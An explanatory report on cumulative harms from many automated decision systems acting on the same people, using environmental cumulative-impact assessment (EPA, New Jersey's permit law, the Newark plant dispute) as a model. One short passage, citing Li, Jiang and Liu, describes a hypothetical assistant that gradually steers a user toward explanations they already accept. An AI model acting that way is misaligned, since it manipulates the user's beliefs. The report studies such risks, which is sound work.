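# Assessing cumulative harms when many AI systems act on the same population

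## What is a cumulative harm, and why can tests of single AI systems miss it?

Cumulative harm is the total harm to a person or group from everything acting on them, including any added harm when one cause makes another worse. The idea is familiar from environmental health, where it describes neighbourhoods exposed to several sources of pollution at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Cumulative Impacts Policies*, objects that US rules deal with one pollutant and one source at a time, although nobody is exposed to pollutants that way. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem. Employers, landlords, welfare agencies and insurers all use software to score or sort people. Each tests its own software, if it tests at all, but several of these products often score or sort the same people.

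In a hypothetical example, a tenant-scoring product ranks a low-income worker in a US city too low for a flat near the warehouses. In the second week, a warehouse's hiring tool rejects the worker's application because the worker lives too far away. In the third, a fraud-detection program flags the worker's food assistance, and payments stop while an official investigates. In the fourth, the worker takes a night job across town, and the car insurer's pricing model raises the premium because it rates night-shift workers as higher risk.

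The story is made up, but its parts are plausible. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Potential Harms And Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision making and Generative AI* (2025), lists both filtering by distance from work and higher car insurance prices for night-shift workers, under separate headings for employment and insurance. The Nation's *We All Hate AI* reports AI in fraud detection for US food assistance and in decisions on disability benefits. TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI* describes its use on low-income people by landlords, employers and governments. The story adds links between such decisions. Being refused the flat kept the worker's address far from the warehouse, and being refused the warehouse job led to the night shift. Each of the four organisations could have a sound test report on its own software without knowing about these links.

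In this report, an AI system is a deployed product or tool, including older scoring algorithms, that makes, ranks or shapes decisions or content affecting people. A stressor is anything that can worsen someone's health, resources or opportunities, such as diesel exhaust, poverty or a low tenant score. The opposite of a stressor is a resource, such as savings or a program that finds benefits a family did not know it could claim. Exposure is a person's contact with a stressor, including how often it happens, how much is at stake, and whether the person can avoid it. Vulnerability is anything that makes the same exposure do more damage. For example, three weeks without food assistance may only irritate a household with savings but cause a household without them to miss a rent payment.

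The population is the defined group being assessed for harm, such as the tenants of one district or the disabled adults on one state's benefits. The choice of population also determines which AI systems the assessment includes.

### What evaluators test now

The simplest form of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which a model is scored. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a model can solve algebraic equations on a standard test set. Such a score describes the model before it is deployed.

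Other evaluators study a product in use. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-stage procedure and illustrates it with a classroom chatbot. Teachers, school leaders and the community first name their concerns, in this case over-reliance. The evaluators then identify behaviour they can observe, such as teachers reviewing content less carefully, run tests and continue monitoring. This procedure takes account of the setting and of effects over time, but the example still covers only one chatbot in one kind of setting.

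A bias audit compares outcomes between groups. US regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if it is also statistically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result can depend on whether positions are audited together or separately. The study covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all scored by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But about 11% of the positions that could be tested individually showed adverse impact against Black applicants. In the pooled ratio, lenient positions had offset harsh ones. Auditing each position separately is stricter, but it still cannot show what happened to the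 same applicant elsewhere.

Impact assessments also cover consequences outside the organisation. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) includes a card for a system that matches applicants with housing benefits. The risks it lists include bias from historical housing data and the repetition of past approval patterns. The criteria in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cover how impacts differ between people and change over time. The closing question is whether the positive impacts of "the AI system" outweigh the negative ones. For the worker above, that would mean four assessments, each with its own answer.

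A review of the research literature supports this. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. About 57% of the measures examined the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while about a quarter looked at how users and outputs interact. The widest category was a single system with all its parts. Most of the search covered papers from 2017 to August 2023, so newer measures may be missing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes documentation schemes, audits, the EU AI Act and the voluntary US risk framework as applying to individual models, datasets, systems or evaluations.

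Testing one system at a time is reasonable because a developer can repair only its own product, and a test of one product is easier to repeat. The harder obstacle to testing systems together is getting the data. Bommasani and colleagues note that a study inside one firm cannot show whether rejection there predicts rejection at the next, because it does not track applicants across employers. They could track applicants this way only because a vendor serving 156 employers gave them access to its data.

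The harms that single-system tests miss may fall unevenly. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that employers use automated screening mainly for poorly paid work in shops and call centres, so the harm falls mostly on lower-income people. No standard definition of fairness captures this, since each tends to cover a single decision-making system. The reasoning is valid, but the premise that screening is concentrated in poorly paid work needs more evidence than the essay offers. Most positions in the pymetrics data were white-collar, with warehouse-type labour as the main exception.

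### Ten candidates, three firms

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what single-system tests miss. Three firms are hiring from a pool of ten great candidates, and each firm wrongly rejects two of them. The table numbers the candidates and compares two ways this can happen.

| | All firms reject the same two | Each firm rejects a different two |
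|---|---|---|
| Firm A rejects | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Firm B rejects | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Firm C rejects | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 |
| Error rate at each firm | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 6 | 6 |
| Average offers per candidate | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Candidates with no offer | 2 | 0 |

Every figure a firm could compute about itself is the same in both cases, as are the total number of errors and the average number of offers. Only the last row differs, and that difference determines whether candidates 1 and 2 have a job.

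Toups and colleagues use a grid they call the failure matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker. A cell holds 1 if that decision-maker failed that person and 0 otherwise. An ordinary error rate is the average of one column. Systemic failure occurs when every system a person meets in some domain fails them, which appears as a row of 1s. Even accurate error rates for every system do not determine how many such rows there are, and a firm that audits itself has data for only one column.

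The rows matter because a first offer usually helps a person far more than a second. People can also partly make up for one system's failure by going to another bank or getting a second medical opinion, but this doesn't help if every system fails them.

Bias audits of individual firms can miss this harm too. In another invented case, candidates 1 to 5 belong to one group and 6 to 10 to another, and each firm wrongly rejects one person from each group. All three firms reject candidate 1 from the first group, but in the second group firm A rejects candidate 6, firm B candidate 7 and firm C candidate 8. Each firm selects four out of five people from both groups, so the ratio of selection rates in its audit is a perfect 1. Yet one person in five from the first group gets no offer, while everyone in the second group gets at least one. Agreement can also differ between groups in real models. Toups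 and colleagues found that skin-disease models agreed with one another more, whether right or wrong, on images of darker skin.

The example assumes that everyone applies to all three firms and that each firm has room for everyone it wants to hire. It also covers only one domain, where a single success makes up for the failures. The worker's month is different, because a job offer does not house anyone and an approved flat does not restore a food payment. Systemic failure is therefore one form of cumulative harm, and an unusually simple one. A person can be seriously harmed by several systems without being rejected by all of them.

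### Other things that accumulate

Writers on AI use words like "cumulative" for several different situations, and each requires different evidence to study. Cumulative harm in the sense used so far arises when many systems act on the same people, even if each acts only once. Detecting it requires linking a person's or community's records across organisations.

Harm that builds up as a single system acts repeatedly on one person is a different problem from harm caused by many systems together. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make alternatives harder to consider. They present this as a scenario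 to investigate and do not claim that it is common. Their definition of the risk also includes recurring institutional decisions, so the two problems are not sharply separated. Their main case is conversational AI, though, and studying it requires following a user over time. *HALF* (2025) similarly uses "cumulative impact" for the disadvantage that builds up as biased recommendations filter what a person sees.

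Effects can also accumulate inside one product. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model responds accordingly, so a moment of stress leads to a formal report. The employee used only one application, but several components from different suppliers contributed to the result.

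Sometimes harm adds up across people instead. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) discusses the Grok chatbot, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole pattern would rate 4 or 5. Rules applied to one incident at a time can miss this kind of harm, even though most of the people affected may have encountered the system only once.

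Other harms affect society as a whole. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "systemic risks" for broad harms that follow from widespread deployment, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the labour market as an example in *International AI safety report 2026*. These risks are to institutions or markets, and the evidence for them consists of trends, so assessors don't need to trace any particular person.

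These situations can overlap. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, is a property of a whole market. It becomes a cumulative harm to an applicant when one firm after another rejects them using similar models.

### How evaluation frameworks have treated the idea

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) set out an early version of this idea in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared for the Council of Europe. They wanted project teams to consider whether their system could add to wider harms when it operates "in tandem with" other systems. They said teams would find this hard because cumulative impacts tend to be incremental and often involve several actors or projects affecting the same population.

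The question was good but narrower than the worker's problem. It covered systems that "serve similar functions or purposes", which would leave out the combination of a tenant score and a hiring tool. Its example was the effect of the spread of customer-service chatbots on employment, a harm to the labour market at large. The builders of one system had to answer the question, and they would rarely know what else was acting on their users. The framework suggested further research and consultation for a full answer, but gave no method for combining the results.

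Two years later, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers, which are capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, evaluators would measure how often a model produces false statements, whether people believe them, and how they affect public knowledge or trust in the media. The researchers noted that some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions and show up only at scale. Their survey of existing evaluations, which ran to October 2023, found few that covered human interaction and few that covered systemic impact.

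They drew on safety engineering, where an older approach was to examine each component separately and add up the results to judge the whole. That approach fails when the components interact. By the same reasoning, sound assessments of four separate products do not show how the products together affect the worker over the month. But they defined their outermost layer as the impact of "an AI system" on its surroundings, so they applied the lesson to a single system and its setting and did not extend it to all the systems around a person.

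Later frameworks are broader but keep that starting point. Schwartz and Waters use the closest wording. Their third layer of evidence concerns "cumulative impacts across organizations and over time", and they compare it to disease surveillance. But their sample questions are about whether "this tool" saves staff time or shifts liability to frontline workers, so the impacts accumulate across the many places that use a tool. Neumann and Singh want audits to follow interactions between components in an application's supply chain.

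The Turing Institute's proposal has since developed into HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's official but not legally binding guidance. In February 2026 the Council's Committee of Ministers approved supporting materials for it. According to the *HUDERIA Model* (2026), these materials help users map "an AI system's" context, design and deployment.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "diffusion effects" for the aggregate results of widespread deployment and of interactions between systems, and argues that some of these effects cannot be predicted from the model alone. Its examples are monoculture and cascading failures in financial markets. It proposes a broader set of governance mechanisms that apply to companies and AI agents as well as models.

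A closer precedent is *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights* (2023), which considers how separate data projects run by different actors affect residents' rights as the projects accumulate in the same city. The analysis starts with a place and its residents, as environmental assessments of cumulative impact do.

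## How do environmental agencies assess many burdens on one community?

About 50,000 people live in the Ironbound, a neighbourhood of Newark, New Jersey, near the state's largest rubbish incinerator, three gas-fired power plants and the country's fifth-largest sewage treatment plant. This description comes from *Complaint in Lieu of Prerogative Writs* (2025), a lawsuit by the Ironbound Community Corporation, a neighbourhood nonprofit that is trying to stop a fourth power plant. According to the complaint, the two postal districts covering the Ironbound contain 44 facilities of the kinds that New Jersey's environmental justice law regulates. About one in four children in Newark has asthma, three times the national rate, according to Inside Climate News' *With NJ's Tough New Environmental Justice Law in Place*.

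Each of those facilities can comply with its own permit while the total burden on residents keeps growing. In a strategic plan quoted in its *Interim Framework for Advancing Consideration of Cumulative Impacts* (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) conceded that a company often finds it easier to add an eighth facility to a community that has seven than to build in a community that has none.

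Regulators have mostly handled chemicals one at a time too. William Boyd of the University of California, Los Angeles, described the consequences at an October 2024 workshop, which the National Academies summarised in *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2025). When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, about 65,000 chemicals were already on the market, and the law presumed them safe. The EPA has since spent decades on risk assessments of single substances such as formaldehyde, and it cannot regulate a substance until the assessment is complete. A conventional assessment of one chemical also doesn't account for the poverty or illness of the people who breathe it. Testing a hiring tool and a tenant score separately leaves a similar gap.

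### From combined risks to cumulative impacts

The pressure to change this came from the environmental justice movement, which campaigns against the concentration of pollution in poor and minority communities. In a 1987 national study, the United Church of Christ found that the location of commercial hazardous waste facilities was more closely associated with race than with any other factor it tested.

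The EPA's 2003 *Framework for Cumulative Risk Assessment* defined this kind of assessment as analysing, characterising and possibly quantifying the combined risks from multiple agents or stressors. Assessors could then start with a population and examine everything affecting it, whereas older assessments had started with a substance.

A year later the National Environmental Justice Advisory Council, a group of outside advisers to the EPA, reported on communities with multiple stressors. The report's main contribution was to add the idea of vulnerability, by describing the physical and social deficits that disadvantaged communities start with. The council also wanted officials and residents to begin by agreeing that many stressors were present, which it saw as a first step towards trust.

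California's environmental agency adopted a working definition of cumulative impacts in 2005. It covered exposures and effects from the combined emissions and discharges in a geographic area, whatever their source, and took sensitive populations and socioeconomic conditions into account where data allowed.

The EPA's interim framework of November 2024 is broader still. Its definition covers all the stressors that people face together, whether chemical or nonchemical, and what those stressors do to their health and daily lives. Nonchemical stressors include poverty, extreme heat and the lasting effects of discriminatory housing policy. But the framework is guidance for EPA staff and gives residents no enforceable rights. According to the framework, a federal court had also barred the agency from using civil rights law to impose cumulative-impact requirements on anyone in Louisiana.

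Meanwhile, the EPA had asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, to examine the science behind the practice. Their consensus report, published in 2025 under the same title as the workshop summary, recommended expanding the EPA's framework to cover more dimensions of health and well-being. The committee tried out its recommendations on eight cases, including Louisiana's industrial "cancer alley", the Los Angeles wildfires and the train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio.

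### Risk assessment and impact assessment

Cumulative risk assessment estimates the probability of harm from combined exposures, in numbers where possible. In a hypothetical example, a factory, a dry cleaner and a rail yard each add 4 cases of cancer per million people over a lifetime. If the risks add up, the neighbourhood faces 12 cases per million, which exceeds a limit of 10 that each source meets on its own.

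Putting unemployment or a missing clinic on that scale takes a great deal of extra evidence. Cumulative impact assessment, the broader method, does not require assessors to put them on that scale. To inform a particular decision, they use measurements, statistics and residents' accounts to describe the combined effect of stressors on a community. The two methods overlap, and the EPA treats a risk estimate as one possible input to an impact assessment.

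Specialists disagree about how closely to combine impact assessment with risk assessment. Boyd warned at the National Academies workshop that adding impact assessment to full risk assessments would make a slow process slower. He preferred to screen for several types of stressor and set simple hazard-based triggers for initial action. Tracey Woodruff of the University of California, San Francisco, saw more scope for using laws that already protect susceptible groups, such as the Clean Air Act.

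The choice of method depends largely on what the decision-maker needs to know. A regulator deciding whether a neighbourhood already has too much pollution for another incinerator may need only a comparison with other neighbourhoods. A city choosing between cleaner buses and replacing lead pipes needs an estimate of how much each would improve health, which a trigger cannot provide.

### The stages of an assessment

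The EPA divides cumulative impact assessment into four stages: initiation, scoping and problem formulation, assessment, and informing decisions. It illustrates these stages with work in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where its regional office used a closely related procedure borrowed from health impact assessment.

At initiation, officials establish which decision the assessment will serve, what powers they have and whether an assessment is feasible. A cluster of polluting facilities, high rates of illness, a new permit application or residents' complaints can all prompt one. Complaints prompted one in Cuyahoga County, where communities told the EPA about racial, economic and environmental disparities, and local leaders raised the danger of lead exposure after an explosion at a smelter in the town of Bedford. Before finishing the assessment, the EPA made a preliminary check with a mapping tool and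 began warning schools and childcare centres within five miles.

During scoping, assessors choose the area, period, stressors, data and methods, and define the options that the decision-maker will compare. In Cuyahoga County, the EPA described existing conditions and then checked with community partners whether its description matched what they saw. Together they settled on three concerns: lead, Black maternal health and mortality, and air quality and asthma. An assessor who started from a list of regulated chemicals would probably not have identified maternal health as a concern.

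In the assessment stage, the team gathers evidence on current conditions and projects how each option would change exposures and health. It also examines who is most vulnerable, whether one stressor dominates and whether several have a combined effect. The evidence is often coarse because privacy laws restrict access to individual health records, so assessors have to use figures for whole districts. The Cuyahoga team added local sources to its description of the county and identified possible actions and organisations to carry them out.

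Finally, the assessors describe how each option would affect people, especially those with the heaviest burdens, and document their methods and reasoning. The EPA and its partners in Ohio agreed on actions and drafted a community action plan. When the framework appeared, they were still working out how to report regularly on whether everyone was keeping their commitments.

The National Academies include that follow-up in their five-step process, which has community engagement throughout and ends with monitoring and evaluating the decision after it takes effect. Follow-up matters because an assessment is partly a forecast. If nobody measures what happens after a factory installs filters, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, and the next assessment repeats any mistakes.

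Residents can contribute at every stage of an assessment: they can raise the concern that starts it, help choose the stressors, collect measurements and design the remedies. Some of what they know is missing from official data. The EPA notes that some tribal members take in more contaminants than standard exposure scenarios assume, because they eat more food from local waters and land. At the National Academies workshop, Janet Currie of Princeton University suggested that communities use inexpensive air sensors where the official monitoring network has gaps. But the EPA says the degree of involvement depends on the circumstances, and it accepts that an agency may consult residents when developing a tool but not when applying it to them.

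### Resources and omissions

The EPA attributes cumulative impacts to the absence of beneficial things as well as the presence of harmful ones. Tree cover, clean drinking water, health care and safe housing help people withstand pollution. The National Academies recommend that assessors distinguish such resources from stressors.

Assessors have practical reasons to report burdens and resources separately. Two districts with identical air can have different asthma outcomes if only one has a clinic. Resources may also be easier to change than burdens, since a city can open a clinic years before it can move a motorway. And if assessors report only a net figure, a new park can appear to cancel out a new incinerator, even if the people who breathe the smoke don't use the park.

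Under the EPA's "fit for purpose" principle, assessors match the work to the decision it will inform, so they do not have to assess every exposure. They can leave out exposures and effects that have little bearing on the decision, use qualitative evidence where numbers are missing, and include a few elements of the method in another analysis when a separate assessment would be impractical. In Rockford, Illinois, the EPA carried out a shortened health impact assessment for a neighbourhood redevelopment plan, drawing partly on what residents and others had said during earlier projects.

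The principle makes assessment feasible, but it also gives an unwilling agency an easy excuse to avoid it. The EPA lists time, budget, data and legal authority among the acceptable constraints, and it does not expect staff to consider cumulative impacts in every decision. The main safeguard is documentation, since residents can at least challenge the methods and choices an agency explains.

### New Jersey's permit law

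New Jersey turned the idea into a rule that can stop a project. Governor Phil Murphy signed the state's Environmental Justice Law in September 2020, and the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (NJDEP) put detailed rules into effect in April 2023. Antzoulis (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, explains how they work. The law covers eight kinds of facility, including landfills, scrap metal yards and major sources of air pollution, if they are in an "overburdened community". This is a census block group, a small statistical area, that meets any one of three conditions:

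- at least 35% of households have low incomes;
- at least 40% of residents identify as minority or as members of a state-recognised tribe;
- at least 40% of households have limited English.

A company that wants to build or expand such a facility, or to renew a major air permit, must write an environmental justice impact statement. Under NJDEP's *Environmental Justice Law & Regulations* (2025), the company then presents the statement at a public hearing in the community, accepts comments for at least 60 days and answers all of them in writing. The time limit for deciding on the permit is paused until these steps are finished.

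New Jersey's rules list 26 stressors. Many are forms or sources of pollution, such as ozone, heavy lorry traffic, contaminated soil and sewage overflows. Others are shortages of resources, including recreational open space and tree cover, that the National Academies would count as benefits. Only unemployment and education are listed under social conditions. Income, race and language determine whether the law applies to an area but do not count towards its stressor total.

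According to the environmental consultancy ALL4, NJDEP simply counts the stressors on which the community is worse off than a reference point elsewhere in New Jersey, then compares that count with the total for the comparison area. For example, a hypothetical block group that is worse off on 18 of the 26 stressors would have "adverse cumulative stressors" if the comparison total were 13.

Under Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023), NJDEP must then refuse a new facility's permit if the project, "together with other environmental or public health stressors", would cause or contribute to a burden higher than other communities bear. This addresses the problem of the eighth facility, because the seven already there now count against the applicant. An applicant can avoid refusal by showing that the project serves a compelling public interest in the community. When an existing facility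 applies to expand or renew its permit, NJDEP can impose conditions but cannot refuse, so the law does more to prevent new burdens than to remove existing ones.

### A power plant in Newark

The first decision under this program concerned a proposed fourth power plant in the Ironbound. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy cut power to the Passaic Valley Sewerage Commission's sewage works in the neighbourhood, and 840 million gallons of raw sewage flowed into local waterways, NBC New York reported. The commission wanted a gas-fired plant as a backup and applied for a permit in January 2020, before the law existed. NJDEP reviewed the project under a temporary order that applied parts of the law while officials wrote the rules. Ana Baptista, an Ironbound activist and professor at The New School, told Inside Climate News that the order did not let regulators refuse the permit.

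The Ironbound Community Corporation reported that 202 people attended a virtual hearing in April 2022, and that 50 of the 53 speakers and all but four of the 446 written comments opposed the plant. An engineer working for the opponents argued that batteries could cover any likely power cut. The longest in thirty years, apart from Sandy, had lasted 11 hours, and the electricity company had raised its substations above expected flood levels after Sandy.

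The commission replied that renewable sources could not meet its requirement of 34 megawatts for two uninterrupted weeks. According to the lawsuit, it never explained why it needed two weeks when Sandy had cut the power for about two days. NJDEP asked for the reason in December 2022 but did not mention the point in its eventual decision. If this account is right, the commission largely settled the outcome at the scoping stage by setting a requirement that batteries could not meet, and extra evidence about asthma or air quality would not have changed that.

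NJDEP let the project proceed in July 2024 because it served a compelling public interest. NJDEP's *Environmental Justice Newsletter* (2024) lists the conditions. The commission may run the plant only in emergencies and for routine maintenance checks, and it must install solar panels and fit pollution controls to existing boilers that lack them. The announcement gives no total for the stressors on the neighbourhood. The process still narrowed the project. The commission dropped an earlier idea of selling electricity to the grid after talking to community representatives and NJDEP. The condition on emergencies also ruled out its plan to run the plant at other times in return for cheaper power.

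The two sides still disagree about whether pollution will rise. NJDEP's commissioner, Shawn LaTourette, said the conditions would ensure a net decrease, according to ABC News' *New Jersey to allow power plant hotly fought by Newark residents*. The Ironbound Community Corporation says the final permit lets the works emit more nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and other pollutants than before. Both could be right, because actual emissions may fall even if the permitted limit rises. Only measurements after the plant opens would settle the disagreement. The plant's pollution also has to be weighed against the risk of a sewage spill, which would harm many of the same residents.

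In June 2025 the commission awarded the construction contract, and the Ironbound Community Corporation and the city of Newark sued. By March 2026, two judges had ordered construction to stop, according to Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey's Tough Environmental Justice Law Is Now in the Courts*. In February 2026, the EPA rejected a separate petition against the plant's operating permit.

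### The practice in 2026

Federal work has largely stalled. On November 14, 2025, the EPA told the National Academies to stop all work on their project, so the prepublication version of their report became final. The EPA had also collected public comments on its interim framework, but the government did not assess them. Outside researchers eventually did, as the Union of Concerned Scientists describes in *UCS Report Lays Out Steps Needed to Turn Cumulative Impacts Assessments into Action* (2026).

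The reviewers identified themes in 101 documents. Most commenters agreed that agencies need to consider environmental and social burdens together. They asked for clear legal authority, defined responsibilities and coordination between levels of government. They also wanted agencies to track results and change programs that were not working. People who comment on such a framework are not representative of the public, so their agreement shows little about wider support. Their recommendations are more useful because they concern what happens after an assessment, on which the EPA provides little guidance.

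California, Connecticut, Minnesota and Massachusetts have similar laws or requirements, according to Inside Climate News, and some observers think a New York law may prove tougher than New Jersey's. Virginia is strengthening its guidelines so that companies seeking permits consider the cumulative impacts of pollution (Hafner, 2026, *Virginia boosting guidelines for environmental justice when permitting projects*).

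New Jersey's rules face the most serious legal test. Recycling and construction groups argue that NJDEP went beyond the law, and the recyclers call the rules an "existential threat" to their industry. An appeals court rejected their challenge in January 2026, but in July the state's Supreme Court agreed to hear parts of it. As Antzoulis explains, the rules stay in force while the court considers the case.

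Some of the disputed points would arise in any cumulative assessment. One is where a community ends, since NJDEP applies the rules to facilities on uninhabited land next to an overburdened area. Another is the status of the state's online map of stressors. NJDEP says the map is guidance, which applicants may ignore if they get the same data elsewhere. The construction group argues that it works as a binding rule, because it determines whether the law covers a facility and what pollution controls the owner must propose. NJDEP adopted the map without the public consultation that a formal rule requires, and it updates the data twice a year.

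## What counts as exposure to an AI system, and how can it be counted?

New Jersey's officials can count the stressors on a neighbourhood because they have a list of 26 and a map of where each one occurs. No such list or map exists for the AI systems that act on a population, and making one would first require deciding what to count. Environmental scientists have terms for each step from a factory to an illness, and the table gives a proposed AI counterpart for each term.

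| Environmental term | AI counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where a pollutant comes from | The organisation using the system, and the vendor that supplies it | A landlord and the company that sells it tenant scores |
| Stressor: what can do the damage | An action by the system | A low tenant score |
| Exposure: contact with the stressor | An occasion on which the system acts on someone | Applying for a flat whose landlord uses the score |
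| Dose: how much gets into the body | How far the system's output changes what happens to the person | A refusal that the landlord would not have made without the score |
| Vulnerability: what makes the same exposure do more damage | The same | Having no savings when a benefit payment stops |
| Health effect: the resulting illness | Lost income, housing, health, time or dignity | Eviction after a missed rent payment |

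The source has two layers because the organisation making the decision has often bought its software from a vendor, which can repeat one fault across many customers. De Liban's *AI Means 'Oh No' for Low-Income Americans* gives an example from Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. One developer of Medicaid eligibility systems has won $6 billion in contracts, although its systems have failed in similar ways in several states.

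Dose is the hardest toxicology term to apply to AI systems. Exposure happens at the skin, mouth or lungs, and dose is the amount that gets into the body. If a hiring model ranks an applicant low but the recruiter would have rejected them anyway, the applicant was exposed to the model but received almost no dose. To measure the dose, an assessor would need to know what the recruiter would have done without the model.

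US federal agencies must decide whether an AI use is "high-impact", which depends on whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this can be very hard to tell, and that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. A count of exposures can use the easier test and leave dose to studies designed to measure it.

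Algorithmic harm takes more forms than illness does. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) sorts 175 instances of harm to disabled people, drawn from 76 publications, into five categories. Allocative harm is the loss of a resource or opportunity, such as a benefit. Representational harm includes stereotyping, and quality-of-service harm arises when a product works less well for some users. The other two are interpersonal and societal harm. In one instance, a form's question about type of disability had no option for depression or anxiety, so the person could continue only by falsely answering that they had no disability.

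An assessor could use these categories as a checklist of outcomes. The counts do not measure how common each harm is, because they reflect what researchers chose to write about. Wang and colleagues also found that most of this research covers one kind of system or one disability community, so it rarely shows how several systems affect the same person.

### Where the comparison with pollution strains

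Many people benefit from exposure to AI systems, whereas hardly anyone benefits from breathing soot. A hiring model that turns one applicant down recommends another, and an automated benefits system may approve a claim faster than an official would. Gilman (2020), in *Poverty Lawgorithms*, a guide for lawyers with low-income clients, mentions phone apps that log working hours for wage claims and software that fills in petitions to clear a criminal record. *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions* sets out ways to use AI against poverty, along with risks such as job losses and entrenched bias. An exposure count should therefore be neutral at first. An assessor can record every contact and then decide whether each one acted as a stressor or a resource, since the same system can be either for different people.

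AI systems also change more than pollutants such as benzene, whose chemistry stays the same. A vendor can retrain a hiring model in March and make the results of a February test obsolete. Environmental agencies account for changes in factories' fuels and filters by dating their measurements. That would work for AI too if each system kept a stable identifier, but many do not. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that some US agencies give their AI uses no unique identifier. The researchers had to match entries from 2024 and 2025 by agency and name, which worked for a little over 1,000 of the more than 3,600 uses in 2025.

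People also respond to the systems in ways that make exposure harder to count. Applicants who hear that software scans for keywords rewrite their CVs. Others expect a refusal and stop applying, which leaves them worse off, but an assessor who counted only contacts would record their lower exposure as an improvement. Behaviour, such as diet, also affects exposure to pollution, so exposure scientists ask people what they do. Assessors of AI systems would likewise have to ask people which jobs, flats and benefits they decided not to apply for.

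The last difficulty is that two applicants rejected by the same model may live a thousand miles apart, whereas everyone in the Ironbound breathes roughly the same air. An assessor can instead define the population by something other than address, such as enrolment in one state's disability program or work in one trade. Some systems are local, such as a municipal one in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that reads number plates to check which vehicles may enter a pedestrian zone.

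Redefining the population leaves the political problem unsolved. A neighbourhood group organised opponents of the Newark power plant, but people rejected by the same tenant score do not know about one another, so it is harder to gather what they know. Legal aid offices, trade unions and disability organisations are probably the best substitutes for a neighbourhood group, since they see many similar cases.

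### An environmental justice approach to audits

In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) have already brought environmental justice into algorithm auditing, though for a different purpose. They argue that auditors should treat an algorithm as part of a larger system that includes people, institutions and the natural environment, and they examine the links between people and nature, nature and technology, and technology and people. They knew of no earlier study of the main concerns of environmental justice within AI impact assessment.

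They cross these links with themes from environmental justice research: the material side of everyday life, community and attachment to place, and relations between humans and the non-human world. This gives a grid of nine cells, each with questions for the auditor. Some of the questions would suit a hiring or benefits system, such as whether access to the system, or to the internet connection it needs, leads to unfair outcomes, whose knowledge the auditors take into account, and how much power affected communities have to shape the audit. Many others concern mining, data centres, electronic waste and damage to habitats, which are effects of the computing infrastructure rather than of decisions about jobs or benefits.

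Rakova and Dobbe also recommend that auditors broaden what goes into an audit and open up what comes out of it, give people meaningful access to redress, and evaluate impacts in a particular place. Opening up means that an audit should report neglected issues, marginalised perspectives and ignored uncertainties, and should not end in a single prescription. One method they describe is deliberative mapping. Researchers applied it to the disposal of the UK's radioactive waste, where specialists and citizens combined numerical decision analysis with discussion.

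Rakova and Dobbe's framework is a set of qualitative questions and deliberately yields no measured total. They want to move away from narrow methods such as cost-benefit analysis, and they cite a survey of 189 people working on or around algorithm audits, which found that practitioners rely mostly on quantitative tools. But two good audits using the framework could not establish which of two communities carries the heavier burden, or whether one community's burden grew over a year. The questions also concern "the AI system", in the singular.

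Their approach is most useful at the scoping stage, when assessors and residents decide which systems to include. It would help keep assessors from counting only what is easy to count. Someone still has to find out afterwards how often each system acts on people and how much is at stake.

### A record of exposure

A useful record of exposure needs at least six fields: the system, the decision it affects, the number of contacts per year, the stakes, whether the person can refuse or go elsewhere, and whether other organisations use the same vendor or model. This list is a proposal, not an established standard. The next table shows an example with invented numbers for a hypothetical group of hourly-paid tenants in one US city who receive food assistance.

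| System | Decision affected | Contacts per person per year | Stakes | Can the person refuse or go elsewhere? | Shared vendor or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
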